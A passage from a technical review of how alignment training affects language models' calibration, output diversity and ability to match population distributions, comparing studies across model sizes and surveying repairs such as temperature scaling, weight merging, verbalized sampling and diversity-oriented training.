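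When they also used token probabilities to score the aligned models, every model they tested scored much lower, often far below zero. Choosing the method that suited each kind of model was reasonable, but it means that the 1.7-point loss reflects narrowing in the percentages the aligned models wrote and leaves out most of the change in the output distribution itself. The 6.5-point gain may also come partly from the change of method.

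*SimBench* measures how well an aligned model can describe a population, while *Spectrum Tuning* measures how well the model's own probabilities match one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared the two abilities directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

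The difference matters in practice for simulated surveys. A common method describes a series of invented respondents to the model, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and collects one answer for each. On 100 questions from US opinion polls, the results of this method had a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.46 from the real results. When the model was instead asked once for the overall percentages, with no invented respondents, the TVD was 0.22.

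Some consistency is realistic, since a real person might well give the same answer twice. But each invented respondent stands for many people who share those six characteristics and still disagree. For 57 of 100 sampled respondent-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 attempts.

Jang and colleagues also tested base models on five simple target distributions. Average TVD was higher in the aligned models than in their base versions, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. All three base models still failed on both targets with five unequal options. But the aligned Llama came much closer to a 70–30 split than its base model did, as it had on the urn task.

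The developers of OLMo 2 released the model after each stage of training, which allows a more detailed comparison:

| Stage | Average TVD from target |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, and RLVR added 0.03. The Mistral model had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF and still moved a long way from the targets, so preference training is not the only cause. Supervised fine-tuning data usually pair each request with one good answer, and a model trained on them may well learn to give one answer with confidence.

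Not all further training has the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, had an average TVD of 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's 0.20.

The loss is therefore smaller for some users than the divergence figures suggest. A pollster who wants the overall percentages can ask the model for them. Someone who needs individual answers to a multiple-choice question can ask for the percentages and sample from them with a random number generator. This works much less well for written opinions or long conversations between simulated people, where nobody can list the possible answers beforehand.

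### When a match is not the aim

A researcher who wants to test a questionnaire before paying for a survey needs a model that reproduces people's disagreements. So does a company that wants to predict how customers will react. Sorensen and colleagues add the example of an AI agent that acts for a user. If its predictions of the user's preferences are well calibrated, it can go ahead when it is confident and ask when it is not.

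In other uses, matching the population's range of answers would be a fault. *SimBench* includes general-knowledge questions that some people get wrong. A good simulation has to reproduce their mistakes, but an assistant should give the right answer. Someone who asks for advice on a moral dilemma also doesn't want a reply drawn at random from public opinion, which could give the next person the opposite advice.

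Even the best models on *SimBench* did very badly, often worse than a uniform guess, on tests of belief in conspiracy theories and of Machiavellianism, the tendency to approve of manipulating others. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training may suppress such views. A psychologist studying these beliefs would count that as a failure, though the developer of a public chatbot might have intended it.

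Steerability also has risks, because a model that adapts to any description or set of examples will adapt to harmful ones. Sorensen and colleagues mention this as a reason a developer might keep a capable base model private. Hu and colleagues are also concerned that if models replace human respondents, marginalised groups lose a chance to influence decisions that affect them, even if the simulations are accurate.

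A developer can have good reasons to want a narrow default, then, but those are not reasons to want a model that can't represent other views when someone asks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether one leads to the other. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism, and trained three models to favour one side. Then they explicitly told the models to answer from the other side. (This is steering by instruction, while *Spectrum Tuning* mostly tested steering by example.)

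During supervised fine-tuning, the models soon came to choose the favoured side on nearly every new question when given no instruction. With more training, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side, including on topics absent from training. The same happened with RLHF and DPO. In most failures, the models could no longer identify which option matched the view they had been told to take, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss.

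Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise which option expressed which view. This restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged, which shows that a developer can keep a preferred default without giving up all of the model's ability to take another side. The experiment doesn't show how much steerability real products have lost, because its training was deliberately one-sided, while commercial assistants are trained for a mixture of aims.

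## Whether the costs shrink as models grow

Most of the models in the comparisons so far had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the most capable assistants are probably much larger. If distributional costs shrink with size, as the loss of accuracy did in Bai and colleagues' experiments, they may matter mainly for small models.

The usual evidence that the tax shrinks is about accuracy. Canale reviewed how alignment problems change with model size and sorted the results in a table as worse, better, and flat or mixed. The alignment-tax row cites three studies. Two are the Anthropic papers by Askell, Bai and their colleagues, which measured accuracy. The third treats the tax as a kind of forgetting and is in the mixed column. In their calibration study, Hu and colleagues say that what appears to be the same work measured accuracy and log loss on held-out text (as perplexity) but not calibration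 or diversity. Canale's table lists calibration in a separate row as improving with size, based on a single study. It has no row for diversity or coverage.

### Separating size from the training recipe

A study that tests only aligned models can't show how the variety lost in alignment training changes with model size. Suppose a small model gives nine different answers in ten tries before alignment training and six after, while a large one gives five before and three after. The aligned model's variety halves as the model grows, but the loss from training falls from three answers to two. Researchers need to test both the base and aligned versions at every size to measure that loss.

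Even then, the alignment training may differ between sizes, because a developer can change the data, the number of steps or the KL penalty from one model to the next. Bai and colleagues saw more narrowing in their larger models and attributed it to training them for longer. Canale defines the tax as the capability a model loses when it is trained to a fixed safety target. This would make sizes comparable, but comparisons of finished releases don't hold safety fixed. Canale's pilot used one recipe for every size of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but it measured how much training each model needed to reach a safety target, not how much capability the model lost.

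The training recipe can matter more than the model's size. In Liu's test of repeated answers, for example, alignment training removed much of the variety from one 14-billion-parameter model's answers but almost none from those of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.

### Surprise in story continuations

The best evidence of a shrinking distributional tax comes from fiction. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, used short stories from *The New Yorker* and a second collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. At each point in a story, a model read everything so far and wrote a continuation at temperature 1, with as many tokens as the author's real next sentence. The same model then scored both texts by how much they surprised it per token:

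$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid \text{story so far},\, t_{<i})$$

Sui divides the model's log loss on the author's sentence by its log loss on its own text, which estimates the model's entropy. A ratio of 2 means the author's sentence was twice as surprising to the model as its own. Alignment training can raise the ratio by narrowing what the model writes or by making it worse at predicting what people write.

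These are the median results for *The New Yorker* in the three families that Sui tested at more than one size:

| Model | Ratio, base | Ratio, aligned | Increase | Surprise at own text, base → aligned (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% | 1.11 → 0.91 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% | 1.07 → 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% | 1.16 → 0.91 |
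| OLMo-3-32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% | 1.09 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% | 1.14 → 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% | 1.11 → 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% | 0.99 → 0.74 |

Size had little effect on the base models' ratios, which changed by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest model in a family. Alignment training raised the ratio in all eight models, but by less in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. In OLMo-2, the tax fell from 38% at 7 billion parameters to 8% at 32 billion, and from 50% to 13% on the workshop stories. The difference in tax between the smallest and largest models was statistically significant in every family on both collections.

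This result is evidence that distributional costs vary with model size. The comparison uses a measure that depends on the model's probabilities and includes base and aligned versions at each size, and the direction is the same in three model families.

The last column of the table shows how much of the tax comes from narrowing. Alignment training reduced OLMo-2's surprisal on its own text by 18% at 7 billion parameters and 7% at 32 billion. Between the smaller and larger models, the reduction fell from 33% to 25% in Gemma-3 and only from 22% to 19% in OLMo-3. The rest of the tax comes from worse prediction of human writing. Adding Sui's figures for the gap between model and human text to the model's surprisal on its own text gives a rough log loss on the human text. After alignment training, this loss rose from 2.40 to 2.70 nats in OLMo-2-7B and from 2.20 to 2.23 in OLMo-2-32B.

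A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, so Sui also had a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, score the continuations of four aligned models. Their ratios fell from more than 3 to between 1.02 and 1.16. The self-scored ratios are still valid as a measure of narrowing, because a model's entropy has to be computed from its own probabilities, but they support only limited conclusions about the stories themselves. Llama scored the continuations by Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B as equally surprising, although their self-scored ratios were 3.90 and 3.29. Sui did not rescore any base models, so it is unknown how the tax would change with size under an outside scorer.

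Sui gives more weight to another measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is less sensitive to self-scoring. PMI is the amount by which the earlier story raises the log-probability of the continuation. It was higher for the models' continuations than for the human authors' sentences, so the models' continuations depended more on the earlier story. On *The New Yorker*, alignment training widened this gap by 0.19 nats in the smallest OLMo-2 model and 0.10 in the largest, and by 0.38 and 0.03 in the smallest and largest OLMo-3 models. Gemma-3 showed the opposite trend. Alignment training narrowed the gap by 0.10 in the 4-billion-parameter model and widened it by 0.15 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

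The training recipe also had a large effect. Alignment training left the surprise ratio almost unchanged in Llama-3.1-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small. OLMo-3-32B had a tax of 39%, about the same as OLMo-2-7B. Changes in training between the two OLMo generations cancelled the gain from the larger size. The largest model in Sui's size comparison had 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger models.

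### Calibration error can fall while confidence rises

Hu and colleagues found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of aligned Gemma-3 models on MMLU-Pro exam questions fell from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.48 at 27 billion, so alignment's damage to calibration also seems to shrink as models grow. But ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

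| Aligned model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.2% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.8% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.8% | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.1% | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

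The last two columns are simple arithmetic on the published figures, and Hu and colleagues do not report them. If a model was underconfident on some of its answers, its true average confidence was lower than the table implies.

On these figures, the largest Gemma-3 model was more confident than the smallest, at about 0.96 compared with 0.80. Its ECE was lower because its accuracy was 34 percentage points higher and its confidence only about 16 points higher. It was also closer to the worst ECE possible at its accuracy. Confidence also increased with size in the Qwen2.5 models, but their ECE rose from 0.33 to 0.45. The tax, meaning the rise in ECE from base to aligned model, fell with size from 0.59 to 0.44 in Gemma-3 and rose from 0.27 to 0.39 in Qwen2.5.

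The lower ECE is still useful, since a confident answer from the larger model is more likely to be right. But the improvement may not hold on harder questions. A model that is always 96% confident has an ECE of 0.01 on a test where it gets 95% right, and 0.66 on one where it gets 30% right.

Stated confidence shows the same effect more directly. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven aligned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence score. The tests were ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. (Shen first had to shuffle the TruthfulQA options, because the right one always came first and a model that always chose A would have scored 100%.)

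The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests and changed little with model size, but accuracy rose greatly. Among the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 34% to 92%, and ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more. On the harder TruthfulQA questions, the largest Qwen2.5 model still had an ECE of 0.13.

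AUROC gives some evidence of real improvement. It rose from 0.52 to 0.66 on ARC-Challenge as the Qwen2.5 models grew, but stayed close to 0.53 in the Llama models. Gemma-3-12B had 89% accuracy and an ECE of only 0.07 on the same test, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

When accuracy rises more slowly, the gap between confidence and accuracy can persist. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested aligned vision-language models on questions about medical images. They measured confidence by how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

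| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56% | 86% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 94% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 95% | 0.30 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55% | 77% | 0.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 81% | 0.19 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55% | 77% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43% | 64% | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47% | 75% | 0.28 |

In the Qwen models, confidence and accuracy rose together, and the gap between them was the same at the largest size as at the smallest. Across 15 comparisons between neighbouring sizes, Byun and colleagues found that calibration improved in eight and got worse in seven. Medical images are a narrow test. Neither this study nor Shen's included base models, so they show how calibration varies among aligned models but not how much alignment training worsened it at each size.

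### Entropy over long passages

A related kind of calibration applies to free text, where no answer is right or wrong. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy-calibrated if its uncertainty when it writes equals its log loss on human writing:

$$H(\hat p) = \mathcal{L}(p^* \,\|\, \hat p)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. Sui's ratio uses the same two quantities, but Cao and colleagues take the difference between them and measure it over much longer passages.

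In one study, base models of up to 72 billion parameters were given the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a computer program, and continued it for up to about 1,000 tokens. Their entropy was too high and grew as the text got longer, so base models are underconfident over long passages. When a model happens to write an odd word, it has to continue from that word, and the errors build up.

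Larger base models were only slightly better. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve in which the error is proportional to $N^{b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. For Wikipedia and stories, $b$ was about 0 in two older model families and about −0.13 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. At −0.13, a model ten times as large has 26% less error. For computer programs, $b$ was about −0.35 in the newer families, so a model ten times as large has 55% less error.

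They explain the difference with a simple model of rare words. Suppose the word of rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and a language model goes off course whenever it writes a word that it saw only once in training. With $m$ words of training data, the chance of this at each step is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

In ordinary text $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps, because it keeps bringing in new rare words. In the programs $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the theory, but the theory gives a reason to expect slow progress on prose.

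Alignment training lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text. In the largest models, it pushed entropy below log loss, so models that had been too uncertain became too narrow. The drop in entropy and the rise in log loss were both larger in the larger Qwen2.5 models, the opposite of Sui's trend. This pattern did not hold reliably in other model families, and Cao and colleagues say settling the question would take more controlled alignment training.

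The two studies tested different model families at several sizes (Sui included Qwen only at 4 billion parameters), so differences in training recipe could explain the conflict. Text length could also matter, since a model slightly too narrow on one sentence may drift further over a thousand tokens.

Findings about base models also conflict. Sui's ratios imply that the models' entropy was less than half their log loss, while Cao and colleagues found that entropy was higher than log loss. Length must explain part of the difference, because entropy grows over a long passage. But an accurate model's entropy should be close to its log loss in the first few steps, so length alone doesn't explain a ratio above 2 on single sentences. Sui's ratios are therefore less trustworthy than the changes that alignment training makes to them.

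A study that reports only entropy calibration error can record an improvement when a model has become worse at predicting human text. Suppose a base model has an entropy of 3.0 nats and a log loss of 2.5, and alignment training brings both to 2.8. The calibration error, which is the gap between the two, falls from 0.5 to zero, but the higher log loss means the model predicts human text less well.

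### Variety of answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models in a family often gave less varied answers than smaller ones:

| Aligned model | Utility out of 10 | Different answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
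| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

Among the Gemma 2 models, utility, which takes quality into account, fell with size along with variety. So although some of the small models' variety may be worthless, that can't explain the results. The larger models were better for a user who reads a single answer, but they lost that lead as the imagined user asked for more answers, because they soon began to repeat themselves.

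The Llama models come from three releases, so they differ in more than size. Within the 3.1 release, the number of different answers fell from 5.24 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 3.20 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter model, from the later 3.3 release, gave less varied answers than the 405-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the training had changed. The closed models show no consistent pattern. GPT-4o gave slightly more varied answers than GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini 2.0 Pro gave less varied answers than the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash.

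Matta and colleagues similarly found that a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters used 40% more varied word sequences over 16 samples than one with 70 billion. Neither study compared base and aligned models at each size. Larger base models might also be less varied, perhaps because they are better at identifying the most likely answer, and alignment training might reduce variety by the same proportion at every size.

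### Predicting a population's answers

In *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues found that scores for predicting human answers rose roughly with the logarithm of model size for both base and aligned models, but faster for aligned models. The smallest aligned models often scored below zero, worse than a uniform guess. Aligned Qwen2.5 models scored 23.8 at 32 billion parameters and 27.6 at 72 billion, compared with 12.3 and 13.3 for their base versions.

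This looks a lot like the "alignment bonus" of Bai and colleagues, and it begins at a similar size. The paper reports that aligned models consistently beat base models above about 10 billion parameters. But OLMo-2's base model was still ahead at 13 billion, so the threshold depends on the model family.

The trend is good news for someone who wants a model to describe a population. But it doesn't show that a larger aligned model's output distribution is closer to the population's, because the aligned models were scored on percentages they wrote down. Stating percentages draws on knowledge and general skill, which both improve with size. Consistent with this, *SimBench* scores had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

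### The trend for each property

| Property | Larger base models | Larger aligned models | Cost of alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise ratio in stories | Flat | Closer to 1 | Shrinks in all three families tested by size |
| Entropy calibration over long passages | Improves slowly, faster on code | Largest are too narrow | Grows in Qwen2.5, inconsistent elsewhere |
| Calibration on exam questions | Good at every size tested | ECE falls in Gemma-3 and rises in Qwen2.5; confidence rises in both | Shrinks in Gemma-3, grows in Qwen2.5 |
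| Variety of repeated answers | Not measured by size | Mostly falls | Not measured by size |
| Describing a population | Improves | Improves faster | Turns into a gain |
| Sampling from a population | Not measured by size | Not measured by size | Not measured by size |

Coverage has no row because the most direct evidence, the pass@k test by Bai and colleagues, used only one model size. OpenAI's calibration result for GPT-4 has the same limitation. It shows that a frontier model could still lose calibration in 2023, but not whether a smaller model with the same training would have lost more.

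The trend can differ between properties even within one model family. As Qwen2.5 models grew, alignment training narrowed their long-form writing more and made them more confident on exam questions, while their descriptions of human opinion improved. A general claim that the alignment tax shrinks with size would be wrong for this family, though it fits OLMo-2 well.

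## Attempts to restore what was lost

An aligned model that has become overconfident or repetitive may have lost the underlying information, or may still have it in a form that ordinary use doesn't bring out. Attempts to repair the model help distinguish these cases. If a new temperature setting or a reworded request restores a property, the aligned model must have kept most of what that property requires, because neither change adds information about the answers. If the repair adds the base model's weights or new training data, the restored ability could have come from those additions.

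### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between the options' raw scores, which flattens the distribution without changing their order. Suppose three options have raw scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$, and 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12 at $T=2.5$. If alignment training had only multiplied every gap by 2.5, sampling at $T=2.5$ would undo this exactly.

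Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried temperature scaling on models that Anthropic had trained with the RLHF procedure of Bai and colleagues. The models' probabilities were very badly calibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

Changing a single temperature setting adds no information about which questions a model is likely to get wrong, so this result suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information behind it. A low calibration error alone would be weaker evidence, because a model that is equally confident about everything could also have a low error at the right temperature. But Kadavath and colleagues plotted accuracy against probability at many levels, and a match across those levels is harder to produce by adjusting average confidence.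 They described their test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can repair.

Changing the temperature can't correct a wrong top answer because it doesn't reorder the options. On two-option questions, it also leaves AUROC unchanged, since a larger gap between the scores means higher confidence at every temperature. If a model's confidence no longer separates its right answers from its wrong ones, changing the temperature therefore can't restore that separation.

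Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labelled examples for each task. The 2022 result suggests that one temperature can sometimes serve several tasks, but the amount of overconfidence may vary even within one answer. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues predicted a separate temperature for every token. Their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks and kept the performance gains from RLHF.

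Temperature works less well for written answers. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely, including nonsensical ones. If the chance of a bad token rises from 0.1% to 1% per step, the chance of at least one in a 200-token answer rises from 18% to 87%. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked an aligned Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, and it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Higher temperatures sharply reduced the quality of its answers. In Liu's experiments, much of the repetition persisted at a temperature of 1.5.

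Raising the temperature also doesn't correct the confidence a model expresses in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still used confident phrases more often than hesitant ones at the maximum temperature. This makes sense because temperature doesn't change which of two next tokens is more likely.

### Mixing the base model back in

Hu and colleagues tried a repair that can change the top answer. They took the weights of a base model and its aligned version, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and blended them. In the simplest form, the merged model's weights are

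$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

where $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the aligned one. They built merges at steps of 0.1 and tested each for accuracy and calibration. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the results were almost the same. Merging requires no further training.

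On BIG-Bench Hard, the aligned Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 50.7% and an ECE of 0.198, while the merge at $\lambda = 0.9$ had an accuracy of 51.0% and an ECE of 0.074. On GPQA, the merge at $\lambda = 0.7$ had an accuracy of 33.0%, higher than both the base model (31.5%) and the aligned model (29.1%). Its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the aligned model.

These results look like a free improvement, but other tests show a cost:

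| Model | $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Following instructions | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 32.7% | 0.06 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| | 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.05 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.06 | 39.2% | 15.3% |
| | 1 | 37.7% | 0.19 | 73.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| | 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| | 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
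| | 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 49.4% | 0.04 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| | 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.22 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| | 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.34 | 77.6% | 63.1% |
| | 1 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 80.6% | 63.1% |

At $\lambda = 0.9$, the Llama merge recovered nearly all of the calibration lost on MMLU-Pro, but its score for following precise instructions fell by almost half. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma merge kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions but recovered only about a fifth of its lost calibration. Moving further towards the base model recovered more calibration but sacrificed much more of that ability. The claim that merging improves accuracy and calibration together is therefore true of some individual tests, but not of the assistant as a whole.

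Hu and colleagues also report that merging works better in larger models. In Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, merging at the best value of $\lambda$ raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than four points over the aligned model, compared with less than one point at 4 billion. Part of the gain in the two larger models was recovered accuracy that had been lost in alignment training, since the best merges beat the base models by only about 1.9 and 2.5 points. The trend is less regular in Qwen2.5, where the best gains were about 1.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.1 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 7 billion.

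Merging quickly reduced safety. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3-12B fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at $\lambda = 0.9$. Its base model scored 43.2, so adding back a tenth of the base weights removed about two thirds of the safety gain. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1. Every Qwen merge tested scored slightly below the base model's 60.3, although Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is at least as safe as its base model, which anyone can already download.

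Merging shows that one set of weights can have both good calibration and much of the benefit of alignment. It doesn't show that the aligned model still had good calibration hidden inside it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 restores the base model's calibration completely, but only by replacing the aligned model with the base model, and a merge at 0.5 or 0.9 does part of the same replacement.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

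Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues proposed this as a way around typicality bias. A model that always gives its most typical response will answer a request for one joke with a very familiar one, but it can still produce variety when asked for a distribution, because the most typical response to that request is a varied list.

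One study collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes, from models that included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It measured diversity as 100 × (1 − average embedding similarity).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

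Simply asking for a list accounts for about 60% of the improvement for stories and almost 90% for jokes. A model that writes five jokes in one response can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. Human raters also found that adding probabilities did little to increase the variety of jokes. For stories, however, they found that the list with probabilities helped and the plain list barely did.

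*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers within 100 attempts when simply asked for all of them, compared with 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the simple request and 89.3% with the verbalized-sampling prompt.

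The probabilities seem more useful when the proportions matter. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states and compared the results with how often each state appeared as an answer in a large collection of web pages, a stand-in for the undisclosed training data. GPT-4.1's KL divergence from the web distribution was 0.54 when it named one state at a time, 0.44 when it listed them all, and 0.14 when it gave probabilities. As in the earlier comparison of describing a population with sampling from it, the aligned model could evidently state a good deal of information about the frequencies that its ordinary answers didn't reflect.

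In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. It also increased diversity after each stage of training they tested, including supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and RLVR. The gain was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models may have more hidden variety, or they may be better at following an unusual request. The basic version of the prompt reduced quality more in the smaller models, which gives some support to the second explanation.

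Verbalized sampling had little effect on factual accuracy. Across nine models on a test of commonsense reasoning, average accuracy was 32.1% with direct questions and 33.4% with verbalized sampling. The share of questions with at least one right answer in several attempts also hardly changed, from 44.8% to 45.4%. So a prompt that restores varied jokes doesn't necessarily restore correct answers that a model rarely gives. On 353 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell only from 98.2% to 97.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

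### Training for variety

A developer can also change the training itself. Diverse preference optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes only how DPO's preference pairs are chosen. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead pairs the most unusual good response with the most common bad one, so training raises the probability of answers that are both good and rare.

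In a test that asked the model to invent people, DivPO raised the variety of names, cities and jobs by up to 30% over the original aligned model and up to 46% over a model trained with DPO. Its quality was also higher than DPO's. In a story-writing task, diversity rose by about 75% with similar quality. These results suggest that the aligned model could still produce good, unusual answers, because every response in the training pairs came from it. But the first experiment trained and tested the model on a single prompt, so it can't show whether the variety would carry over to other requests.

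Newer methods give the user more control over variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of answers in response to special tokens. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary its answers on demand, and reports that this preserved diversity during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a model learns less from repetitive attempts.

Sorensen and colleagues developed Spectrum Tuning alongside their measurements of distributional alignment. It starts from a base model and replaces ordinary alignment training. Each training example describes a task and then lists, in random order, many answers from the same source, such as one person's survey responses or a series of random draws. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers. Training uses log loss, so the model does best by matching the whole distribution.

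The resulting models gave an average of 37 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts when the prompt contained only a description, compared with about 6 for the base models and 12 for the aligned ones. Their average divergence from the seven target distributions was 0.069, slightly below the base models' 0.083 and far below the aligned models' 0.228. But on standard benchmarks they performed about as well as the base models and generally worse than the aligned ones. They also often ignored precise instructions, such as a request to answer in five words.

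Sorensen and colleagues then applied the same training to models that had already been through ordinary alignment. The average divergence was again 0.069, and the number of distinct valid answers from a description alone was 33, so the loss from ordinary alignment was not permanent. But this training used almost 39,000 sequences of new data. It shows that a model can relearn these properties, but doesn't establish whether the model had kept them after ordinary alignment.

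### Training for calibration

The obvious remedy for overconfidence after RLVR is to add a calibration score to the reward. Earlier attempts improved calibration but lost some accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model, because the update that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence. But their calculation treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence. Training raises accuracy too, which narrows the gap between them, so the conflict is possible but not inevitable.

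Their own method separates the two aims. The model solves a problem and then states its confidence. The reward for a right answer affects only the reasoning, and the reward for good calibration affects only the stated confidence. The calibration target also depends on how many of the model's other attempts at the problem were right. If three of eight attempts succeed, the group's success rate is 0.375, which is more informative than "right" or "wrong". On competition mathematics, this training reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and raised its accuracy as much as ordinary RLVR did.

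Lee and Lee also ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c_a$ and $c_r$ are the stated confidence in the answer and in the reasoning, the reward is

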